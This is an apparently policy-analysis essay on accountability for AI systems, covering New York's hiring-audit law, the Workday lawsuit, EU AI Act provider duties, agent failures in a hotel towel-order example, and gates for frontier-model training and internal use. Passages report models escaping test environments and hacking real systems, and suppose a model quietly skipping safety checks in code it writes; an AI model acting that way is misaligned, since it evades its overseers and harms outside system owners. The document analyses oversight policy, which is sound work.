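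City officials gave these reports little scrutiny. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. They also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP.

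*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) explains that these 32 companies came from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. DCWP was therefore checking employers that had already published something. An employer that published nothing faced little risk unless somebody complained, and applicants who don't know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain.

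DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better complaint handling and closer reviews of audits. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Its lack of evidence is hard to take as good news if it isn't looking. There is also some dispute about its powers. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller found that it could and rarely did. (Timko and Schmidt's firm sells these audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.)

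The law's main duties appear unchanged since then, but the city may enforce them more strictly. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has more money and staff, a new data analysis division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

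### Mobley v. Workday

A federal lawsuit in California is testing whether the vendor can be liable too. Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley and other job seekers allege that its screening tools disproportionately reject people because of their race, age or disability. American employment law is mostly aimed at employers, so the plaintiffs argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent when its software screened applicants. The court let this theory go ahead, partly to avoid loopholes in liability, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

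In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a group action, which more than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss claims against Workday but did not rule on whether the software discriminates (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). On 10 November Workday asked the court to break up the group pursuing the age claims and to reject wider class actions that could include millions of applicants (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). A hearing on the class actions is due in March 2027 (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

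Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It points out that two companies built the three features in dispute, and that each customer chooses whether to turn them on and how to configure them. This argument is serious because the same software has very different effects if one employer ignores a match score and another rejects everyone with a low one, and Workday controls neither choice.

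Suppose a model consistently underrates older applicants and hundreds of employers rely on it. Each employer sees only its own applicants, and none can fix the model. If the vendor isn't liable, a rejected applicant has to sue the employers one at a time, probably without knowing which of them used the score. A Local Law 144 audit wouldn't help, because it doesn't test for age bias.

Private lawsuits like this one have mattered more since April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact, the theory that a practice can be discriminatory because of its results even if nobody intended to discriminate. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had supported Mobley earlier in the case.

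### Bad drafting or the wrong target?

Much of what went wrong in New York could be fixed without regulating vendors. Wright and colleagues would have the law cover any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Gerchick and colleagues would make employers register an audit with the city before using a tool, and would keep all audits in a public archive. With both changes, the city could treat a missing audit as a violation once it knew the employer was using such a tool.

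Stricter enforcement might also make vendors more cooperative. Employers can't lawfully use a covered tool without an audit, so a vendor that withholds the data needed for one should lose its New York customers. But vendors face little pressure while employers can skip the audit with little risk. Five of the first 19 audits that Groves and colleagues found came from vendors with no duty to publish anything, which suggests that some vendors do respond to the market.

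Even if a perfect audit shows an employer that its ratio is 0.6, the employer usually can't find out why the model ranks women lower, or retrain it, though it can drop the software or change the cut-off. It also may not know when the vendor changes the model. Gerchick and colleagues struggled to compare audits from 2023 and 2024 because the reports often didn't identify the model's version. If a vendor updates its model the day after an audit, employers could use the new version for almost a year before anyone tests it.

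Bad drafting and weak enforcement are probably enough to explain why New York has so few audits and why many of them are uninformative. But employers also have no clear way to fix a model that a vendor built, so vendors need duties as well. The city may not be able to impose these directly, but it could forbid employers from using a tool unless the vendor has agreed by contract to share audit data, announce updates and investigate low impact ratios. Large employers could probably negotiate such terms already, but small ones would need the law to require them.

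## General-purpose models and the agents built on them

The developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't know what its customers will do with it, whereas the vendor of a hiring tool knows that employers will use it to assess job applicants. A law firm might use the model to summarise contracts, a pharmacy to answer customers' questions and an employer to compare CVs. The developer tests the model without knowing about these uses, and the businesses can't inspect how it was trained.

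### Testing a model with no fixed purpose

The bank with the loan model could plan its checks because the model had one use. It compared its training records with the people who apply for loans and set a pass mark for predicting missed payments. The developer of a general-purpose model can't tell whether its data represents the right people without knowing whom the model will serve, and no single pass mark suits every use. Suppose a model drops one detail from every 50 documents it summarises. This hardly matters for meeting minutes, but in a hospital the missing detail could be a patient's drug allergy.

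Developers therefore test general abilities, such as coding or answering science questions, and try to provoke harmful answers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose and found that companies tend to run many such tests on their main models. But companies often published too little detail for others to repeat the tests, and none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. This overlap matters because a model can do well on questions it has already seen without being able to answer new ones.

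The pharmacy, by contrast, knows what its customers ask but can't see the model's training data. It can collect 500 real customer questions and have a pharmacist check the model's answers. Even if the pharmacist finds no serious errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, or 60 serious errors in every 10,000 answers. If the pharmacy knew that the training data contained very little about children's doses, it could write more questions on that subject.

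Other companies may adapt the developer's model for a particular use before it reaches the pharmacy. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that these companies often have less technical skill than the developer, although they customise the model for the settings where it can do harm. Nobody in the chain fully understands how the whole system works.

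### What EU law makes the model's provider disclose

The EU AI Act tries to narrow this gap by requiring the model's provider to share information. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating point operations (FLOP, or single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate text, speech, images or video.

The provider must keep a technical file for the authorities, which includes its test results, and separate documentation for companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must supply this second set without waiting for a request and keep it up to date. It covers:

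- the tasks the model is for, and the uses the provider allows;
- the model's architecture, its parameters (the numbers it learns in training) and the forms of input and output it handles;
- what a company needs in order to connect the model to its own software;
- the type and origin of the data for training and testing, and how the provider selected it.

Providers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks too.

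A company building a pharmacy assistant would find the model's test results useful, but the Commission's list doesn't mention them. The documentation has to help the company understand what the model can and can't do, which may require some results, but the provider initially decides how much detail to include. The provider also owes this documentation only to companies that build AI systems. A pharmacy that buys a finished chatbot has no right to it, just as the bank in the earlier example had no right to the credit score's technical file.

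These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

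The AI Office has also opened a channel where companies that build on a model can complain if they think its provider's documentation falls short (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). This is sensible, because these companies are the first to notice when a document is useless. But a small company may hesitate to report a supplier it can't easily replace.

A tool for ranking CVs is clearly high-risk, but a general assistant that could rank CVs among many other tasks is harder to classify. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat such an assistant as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that a disclaimer alone wouldn't be enough if the provider's other materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. This would stop a vendor from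 advertising an assistant to personnel departments while banning recruitment in the terms of service. The draft rule could also cover a huge number of products, since almost any capable assistant can compare two CVs.

### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

Many companies train an existing model further on their own data (fine-tuning). The Act doesn't specify when this makes them the provider of a new model. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The Commission treats a modification as an indication of such a change if it took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

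Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common estimate of training compute multiplies parameters by tokens by six:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The threshold, a third of the model's original training compute, is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A law firm that fine-tunes the model on two billion tokens of contracts uses 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 0.013% of the original compute. The firm would need 2,500 times as much text to reach the threshold.

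If the company doesn't know how much compute the original model took to train and can't estimate it, the European Commission (2025) uses a fixed figure instead. For models below 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which the Act presumes a model is among the most advanced, the threshold becomes a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

| Text for further training | Compute | Share of the original | Provider if it knows the original compute? | Provider if it doesn't? |
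|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion tokens | 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 0.013% | No | No |
| 100 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²² FLOP | 0.67% | No | Yes |
| 6 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 40% | Yes | Yes |

A company that trains on 100 billion tokens could therefore become a provider simply because the original developer kept its figures secret. This could happen in practice, since Wan and colleagues found that training compute is among the things developers disclose least. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

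A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and new data. If the original model was one of the most advanced, the company also takes on the extra duties for such models and must notify the Commission. A company can also become the provider without modifying the model. If a developer outside the EU has clearly ruled out use of its model in the EU, whoever builds the model into a product for the European market counts as the model's provider.

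The threshold is relative because the same amount of new text takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed limit would therefore treat a small change to a big model as more important than a big change to a small one. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the threshold. It wanted to spare thousands of ordinary businesses from duties meant for model developers.

The one-third threshold is better for sparing small companies paperwork than for finding dangerous changes, because the amount of compute used in further training doesn't show its effect on the model. Further training can weaken a model's safeguards while using far less compute than the threshold. The general wording about "significant change" might still cover such training, but the company doing it would have little reason to think so, since the Commission says in its own FAQ that most fine-tuning won't make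 businesses providers.

The test still appears to apply, because the European Commission's FAQ gives the same one-third figure and mentions no replacement. The FAQ isn't binding law, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on it.

### Access through a service or open weights

How a developer releases a model determines who can act when a problem appears later. Many developers keep their models on their own computers and let customers send requests over the internet. Others publish the weights, the model's parameters, so that anyone can download and run the model.

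| | Access through the developer's service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can examine requests and answers, within the limits of its contracts and privacy law | Only the company running a copy can see how people use it |
| Updates | The developer can change the model for every customer at once | The developer can publish a better version, but nobody has to install it |
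| Withdrawal | The developer can cut off one customer or shut the model down | The developer can remove the download, but existing copies keep working |
| Testing by the business | The business can test only the answers, and the model may change afterwards | The business can examine the weights and keep the same version for years |

The Commission's powers have the same limits. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September 2026 that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. A developer that runs its own service could carry out such an order within hours, but one that published the weights a year ago could only stop offering them. The authorities would then have to find the companies that run copies, some of which may have retrained and renamed the model.

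The developer of an open model cannot monitor it, and this matters more as open models improve. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) put them about four months behind the best closed models. So if a new ability makes a closed model risky enough to need careful monitoring, an open model with a similar ability could follow within the year.

Open weights also have advantages for oversight. A hospital could run a model on its own computers, test it for six months and be certain that the tested version is the one its doctors use. Independent researchers can study the model without the developer's permission. Customers can also keep using the model if the developer goes out of business or loses interest. When a developer shuts down a hosted service, every product built on it has to move to another model, even if nobody has tested the product with that model.

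A downloaded model doesn't come with an explanation of how the developer made it. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. EU law partly accepts this by exempting providers of free and open-source models from giving documentation to companies that build on them, unless the model is one of the most advanced. The EU reasons that publishing the weights and architecture already makes the model transparent. The exemption is narrow. A model doesn't qualify if its licence bans commercial use or charges large companies, and exempt providers must still publish the summary of their training content.

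Even so, the exemption withholds information from companies that may especially need it. A business that runs its own copy of a model can't rely on the developer to monitor or repair it, so it needs to know about weaknesses in advance. Many open models come from researchers with no money for paperwork, which is a good argument against a long list of duties, but a short list of known failures would cost them much less.

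### An order for 400 towels

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human supervision, using tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment account. As Reed and colleagues put it, the user sets the goal and the agent decides how to reach it. A developer can test thousands of single answers but can't test every sequence of actions an agent might take with tools the developer has never seen.

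Small error rates also add up over many steps. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a mistake and the agent never corrects its mistakes, a task with 50 steps goes wrong about 40% of the time. Agents often notice and repair mistakes, so this estimate is too pessimistic for many tasks, but it shows why a good score on single questions is weak evidence that an agent will be reliable on long tasks.

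Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its office. The agent found suppliers and managed the stock, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to staff who asked for them. With newer models and better controls, it did much better in Anthropic's own offices. It then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Models have improved a lot since those trials in 2025, but as with the Epic sepsis model, good test results in one workplace didn't carry over to another.

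More companies can be involved in an agent than in a sepsis alert. Suppose a hotel manager asks a purchasing agent to order 400 bath towels. The hotel group bought the agent from a software company, which built it on another company's general-purpose model. The agent finds products and places orders through a catalogue tool from a fourth company. Last week the catalogue switched from listing single towels at €4 to listing cartons of 24 at €96. The agent enters 400 as the quantity, so the hotel buys 9,600 towels for €38,400 instead of 400 for €1,600.

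The hotel group had told the agent to get approval for any price above €2,000. The agent compared this limit with the price of one carton and placed the order.

| | What it can see | What it can change | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The text that passes through its service, but not how many towels the hotel needs | The model and its own standing instructions | The software company's access to the model |
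| Agent builder (the software company) | The agent's steps, its own instructions and the replies from the catalogue | The agent's instructions, tools and built-in limits | The agent, for one customer or all of them |
| Tool supplier | A valid order for 400 cartons | The labels in the catalogue and the maximum order | The order, before it reaches the wholesaler |
| Deployer (the hotel group) | Its own instructions and the bill, and the agent's steps if the builder shares them | The approval rule and the agent's spending rights | Payments, and its staff's use of the agent |
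| User (the manager) | The request and the agent's final message | The wording of the request | The order, if the message makes the mistake obvious in time |

The hotel is the most likely to notice the mistake, perhaps when the lorry arrives, but it knows the least about the cause. The model developer may have a record of the whole exchange, but nothing about it looks wrong among millions of other requests, because some customers do need 9,600 towels. The tool supplier could have prevented the error with a clearer label, but it has no reason to suspect that an agent misread the old one.

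The builder can probably reconstruct what happened if it kept a record of every step, but its first conclusion might still be wrong. It could blame the model for misreading "400", the supplier for changing the catalogue, or the hotel for writing an ambiguous rule, and each explanation would be partly true.

A spending limit on the payment account would have stopped the order whatever the cause. If the account refuses any payment above €2,000, the agent can misread the catalogue and the approval rule without costing the hotel €38,400. A plain-language instruction works only if the model interprets it correctly, so a model error can make it fail too.

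### Hidden instructions and silent updates

The hotel's approval rule was one of several sets of instructions. Developers and the companies that build on their models write "system prompts", standing instructions that the model receives with each request and that take priority over what the user types. Here, the model developer might tell the model to be helpful and finish its tasks, the software company might tell the agent not to interrupt users during routine purchases, and the hotel group then adds its rule about prices. Each instruction is reasonable, but together they make the agent less likely to ask the manager whether 400 cartons is correct.

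*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is hard to work out. Each company usually sees only the instructions it wrote, and users see none of them. Some companies also tell the model to keep its instructions confidential, so asking the model about them isn't reliable. If three companies write ten instructions each, 300 pairs of instructions from different companies could conflict, and no company has the full list to test.

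The researchers also tested whether models treat information differently when it is in the system prompt rather than the user's message. They told six commercial models, in one place or the other, that a person belonged to one of 50 groups, such as a religion or a political movement. All six described groups with more bias when the information was in the system prompt, and the difference was greater in larger models. Position could also affect how the models ranked groups in 40 scenarios about sharing out resources. So a company that tests an instruction by typing it into a chat window may get a different result after moving it to the system prompt. Developers have since replaced at least some of these models, and the size of the effect may have changed. The researchers recommend including system prompts in audits, which would help only if the auditor got the prompts from every company involved.

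Updates to the model can also break safeguards. Suppose the old version multiplied price by quantity before applying the hotel's limit. It would have calculated €38,400 and asked for approval. The developer then replaced it with a version that is better at most tasks but compares the limit with the listed price. The safeguard stopped working even though the hotel and the software company had both tested it and neither had changed anything.

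An agent's average score can improve after a model update even if the agent now fails on cases it used to handle correctly. Suppose the builder has 1,000 test purchases, of which the old version got 30 wrong and the new one gets 20 wrong. If the old version handled 12 of those 20 correctly, customers who make purchases like those 12 are worse off. To find such errors, the builder has to compare the results case by case, and it can only do so if it knows the model has changed. After an unannounced update, the agent therefore needs to go through the testing stage again, but no one at the builder knows this.

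EU law doesn't treat a provider's update to its model as a new model. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its main training run and to include everything the provider does to the model afterward. A provider therefore can't escape its duties by renaming each version, and it must keep its documentation current. But for a developer building an agent on the model, current documentation is less useful than a warning before the update.

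A high-risk system can require a new conformity assessment if it changes in a way its provider didn't plan. For example, a hiring tool could change substantially because another company updated the underlying model. The tool provider's best protection is a contract that lets it stay on a fixed version of the model until it has tested the next one. This only delays the work, since the model's developer will eventually retire the old version.

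### What developers disclose

A business that wants to check a model or agent before building on it depends heavily on what the developer publishes. The best evidence of how much model developers publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have produced since 2023. It scores each company out of 100 on what it discloses about how it built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. In the latest edition, from December 2025, the average score was 41, down from 58 a year earlier.

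In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how customers use their models and the effects of that use. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, got no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. The EU AI Act requires providers to give some of this information to companies that build on their models, so a builder in Europe may know more than the public.

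The fall from 58 to 41 exaggerates how much companies have changed. The researchers revised their criteria in 2025, making several stricter. The share of approached companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, and the researchers had to compile the information on six companies themselves. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. Still, some of the decline is real, because some companies stopped publishing facts they had published before.

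A developer that releases its model's weights isn't necessarily open about anything else. The five developers of open-weight models averaged 50 points, against about 35 for the other eight companies. But IBM accounts for most of this difference, and the other four open-weight developers averaged about 39. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose open models are among the most influential, averaged only 30.

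Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were considerably more open than the rest, especially about data and other inputs. This may be because business customers ask for this information and can buy elsewhere. If so, large customers can get some of the information they need without a law, but this won't help a small company that buys on standard terms. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mostly on each company's own priorities, because the industry has little incentive overall to be open.

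The index was also out of date within months. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) reports that it scored models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and both companies have since released much stronger ones. A company's habits probably change more slowly than its models, so the scores are still a reasonable guide to which developers tend to share information.

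A separate project, the AI Agent Index, documents the technical and safety features of agents already in use. Agents need their own index because readers can learn little about an agent from its model's score. The software company in the towel example doesn't develop a model, so the Transparency Index would never assess it. Even if the model developer had a perfect score, the hotel still wouldn't know which tools the agent can use, whether it has a spending limit or how often it buys the wrong quantity.

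### Should the duties fall on model developers or on those who choose the use?

The argument for regulating model developers is mostly about scale. If 2,000 companies build on a model that sometimes reveals private information from its training data, the developer can fix the problem once. Otherwise, each company would need its own filter, and some of the filters would be bad. Gardhouse and colleagues cite this kind of leak as a risk best handled in the model itself. Developers also tend to have more money and expertise than their customers. If the law puts the duties on customers, developers can pass on risks that customers don't understand and can't control, as American software companies have sometimes done with security.

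On the other hand, a developer can't judge uses it can't see. A locksmith and a burglar may ask the same question about a lock, and a developer responsible for every use has a reason to refuse both. But a company that runs a help service for locksmiths knows who its customers are. Similarly, the hotel group decides whether its agent can spend €2,000 or €200,000, and the model developer can't make that choice safe through testing. Heavy duties on developers could also discourage them from publishing weights, since they can't control what others do with a copy.

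Reed and colleagues suggest dividing the duties according to how much each company contributes to a risk, what it knows and what it can prevent. In regulated fields such as finance, the business using the AI would remain mainly responsible, but the law would also cover the companies that supply it. (Microsoft, which sells AI services, funded the research, although the proposal would bring companies like Microsoft under more regulation.)

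This seems right for most of the towel case. The model developer should announce updates and describe known failures, the tool supplier should label its cartons clearly, and the hotel group should limit what the agent can spend. But if one of them fails to do its part, the way the parts fit together can still cause a mistake, so somebody also has to test the whole agent. The builder is the best candidate because it chooses the model, the tools and many of the instructions. EU law requires the builder to run such tests only if the system is high-risk, and an agent that buys towels probably isn't. The hotel group would have to ask in its contract for the tests to be done and repeated each time the model changes.

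## Frontier models during training and internal use

The software company that built the hotel's purchasing agent could start testing only once it had a released model to build on. But with frontier models, the most capable at any given time, serious harm can happen before release. The model developer's own staff may use a model for months before any customer does, and a thief could copy it the day training ends.

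### Why release can be too late

By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its own software, according to Fortune (2026), and the company's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, later estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026).

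Suppose a new model has learned to make programs run faster by quietly skipping safety checks. Engineers use it for three months, and it writes part of the software that will train its successor. The company then discovers the problem during pre-release testing. It can keep the model from customers, but it also has to find and review all the code the model wrote, and the successor may already have gone through training with some checks missing.

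Models can also harm outsiders while the developer is still testing them. In the summer of 2026, models escaped from internal test environments at companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and some hacked into real systems while pursuing a goal (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). A check before release would have come too late to protect the owners of those systems.

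If a model's weights are stolen, the developer can no longer monitor or recall the model, as with open weights, and the thief can try to train away its safeguards. If the theft happens a month before the planned release, the release tests cannot keep the thief from using the model, whatever their results.

### Four places to stop

The earliest gate comes before a large training run. There is no model to test yet, so the evidence is indirect: how much computing power the developer plans to use, how smaller models trained in the same way perform, and how well the previous model behaved. The developer can also inspect things that already exist, such as the training data and the security of the computers that will hold the weights. Stopping at this point does the developer fairly little harm because staff and chips can do other work, and the main loss is time against competitors.

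During training, the developer saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, and can test each one. A checkpoint may seem weaker than the finished model because it hasn't yet been trained to follow instructions and use tools. The developer could pause training and resume from the last checkpoint without losing much work, but a pause is expensive if the chips sit idle. At a hypothetical $2 per chip per hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle for three days would cost $14.4 million.

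OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit that could apply at this point, based on perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Perplexity can be measured throughout training, so the limit could stop a run before anybody uses the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* but consider other limits better, partly because a developer could cheat. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would have a high perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Pachocki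 concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

Before internal use, the developer has a finished model whose behavior it can test. It can also open access in steps, starting with a few testers in a sealed environment and adding research teams later. According to Johnson, Anthropic did something similar when it delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Stopping at this point slows the researchers somewhat, but they can keep working with the previous model.

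A developer has the best evidence at the gate before release, when it can add months of records from its own staff to the test results. It can also test its misuse classifiers, the software that detects and blocks dangerous requests. But the pressure to launch is also greatest at this stage, because the developer has already paid for the training, may have promised the model to customers, and loses sales if it stops. Anthropic held its Mythos model back for four months, as Constantin reports in *I take responsibility* (2026), and it has since paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers weren't good enough.

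### What is law and what is a promise

No current American or EU rule requires a developer to get official permission at any of these four gates. The table compares the main rules as they stand in December 2026.

| | Status | Training | Internal use | Release | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Test at points chosen in advance, and continue only if the company judges the risk acceptable | The same, if the model is meant for the EU market | Send the EU's AI Office a risk report | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, for breaking the law |
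| California's SB 53 | Law, in force since 1 January 2026 | Publish how the company protects unreleased weights | Publish how it manages the risks, and send the state summaries of its assessments | Publish a report on the model | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
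| White House accord | Promise, signed on 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, with standards still to come | The same | The same | None |

The EU's rules apply earliest in the lifecycle, since the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models also covers risks that arise during development. A company can show that it complies by following the Code's Safety and Security chapter, or it can refuse to sign the Code and prove its compliance another way. Signatories must report a theft of model weights within five days. But each signatory writes its own definition of acceptable risk, so the company determines how strict the limit is.

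The AI Act also applies only to models on the EU market. Its recitals exclude a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that a developer built only to help with its own research might therefore fall outside the rules, even if it is the developer's most capable model.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, so violating its own framework can break the law. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, which is an unusual and valuable requirement. The incident rule is weaker because developers have to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to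 death or injury, when a report can do little to limit the damage. The maximum fine per violation is also low, at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents under California's SB 53. The version that New York's legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments dropped that ban, which was the closest thing in either state to a legal condition on release. Congress could still override both laws, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a continuing debate in Washington about doing so.

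In a White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to four layers of protection for frontier models: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the accord leaves room for later federal legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, critically summarized its terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

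The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on them. Each company must form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, but Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that there is no penalty for missing the date. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the boards' reviews are also due in January.

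This order is awkward because the auditors arrive up to a month before the standards they could check the companies against. New York's hiring law shows what can happen when the company pays the auditor and the auditor chooses the method. The January standards could make the accord much more useful by requiring an auditor's approval before staff start using a new model. If they only require the company to have a monitoring team, the accord won't make internal use conditional on approval.

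### Anthropic's six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described several measures that go beyond what any of these rules require. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in full, including Amodei's statement that no incident had prompted the delay. Some press reports, including Johnson's, conflated this delay with the pause on releases, a separate measure at a different gate.

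Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents these measures as first steps towards a law. It proposes requiring risk assessments whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and suggests a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) adds that Anthropic plans to move more than 100 engineers to safety work and that OpenAI says it has taken a step similar to the pretraining delay.

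The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated how much time these measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median figures for the delay and the two waiting periods. The last row of the table comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which proposes limiting the share of computing power that companies use for capabilities research.

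| Measure | Main assumption | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | The wait continues throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | It starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same two milestones |
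| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | It starts in January 2027 | About a year until AI development accelerates sharply |

A six-week delay to the training run sets Anthropic back only a few days because its research continues. The delayed run can use what the researchers learn during those weeks, so the resulting AI model should be better than it would have been in November. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates this setback. All these figures are medians of wide ranges and depend on a theory of how AI will speed up its own development, so the ranking of the measures is more reliable than the exact numbers.

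The delay caused by a waiting period depends on how much better the new model is. Suppose it lets researchers work 10% faster than the old one. During a 14-day wait, they do 14 days' worth of work at the old pace instead of 15.4. With the new model, they make up the missing 1.4 days' worth in about 1.3 days, so the wait delays them by little more than a day. If the new model doubles their speed, the same wait delays them by seven days. These delays accumulate because each late model also delays the next. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. This is consistent with Lifland's figures, since superintelligence is a later milestone, but it isn't independent support because both estimates come from the same model.

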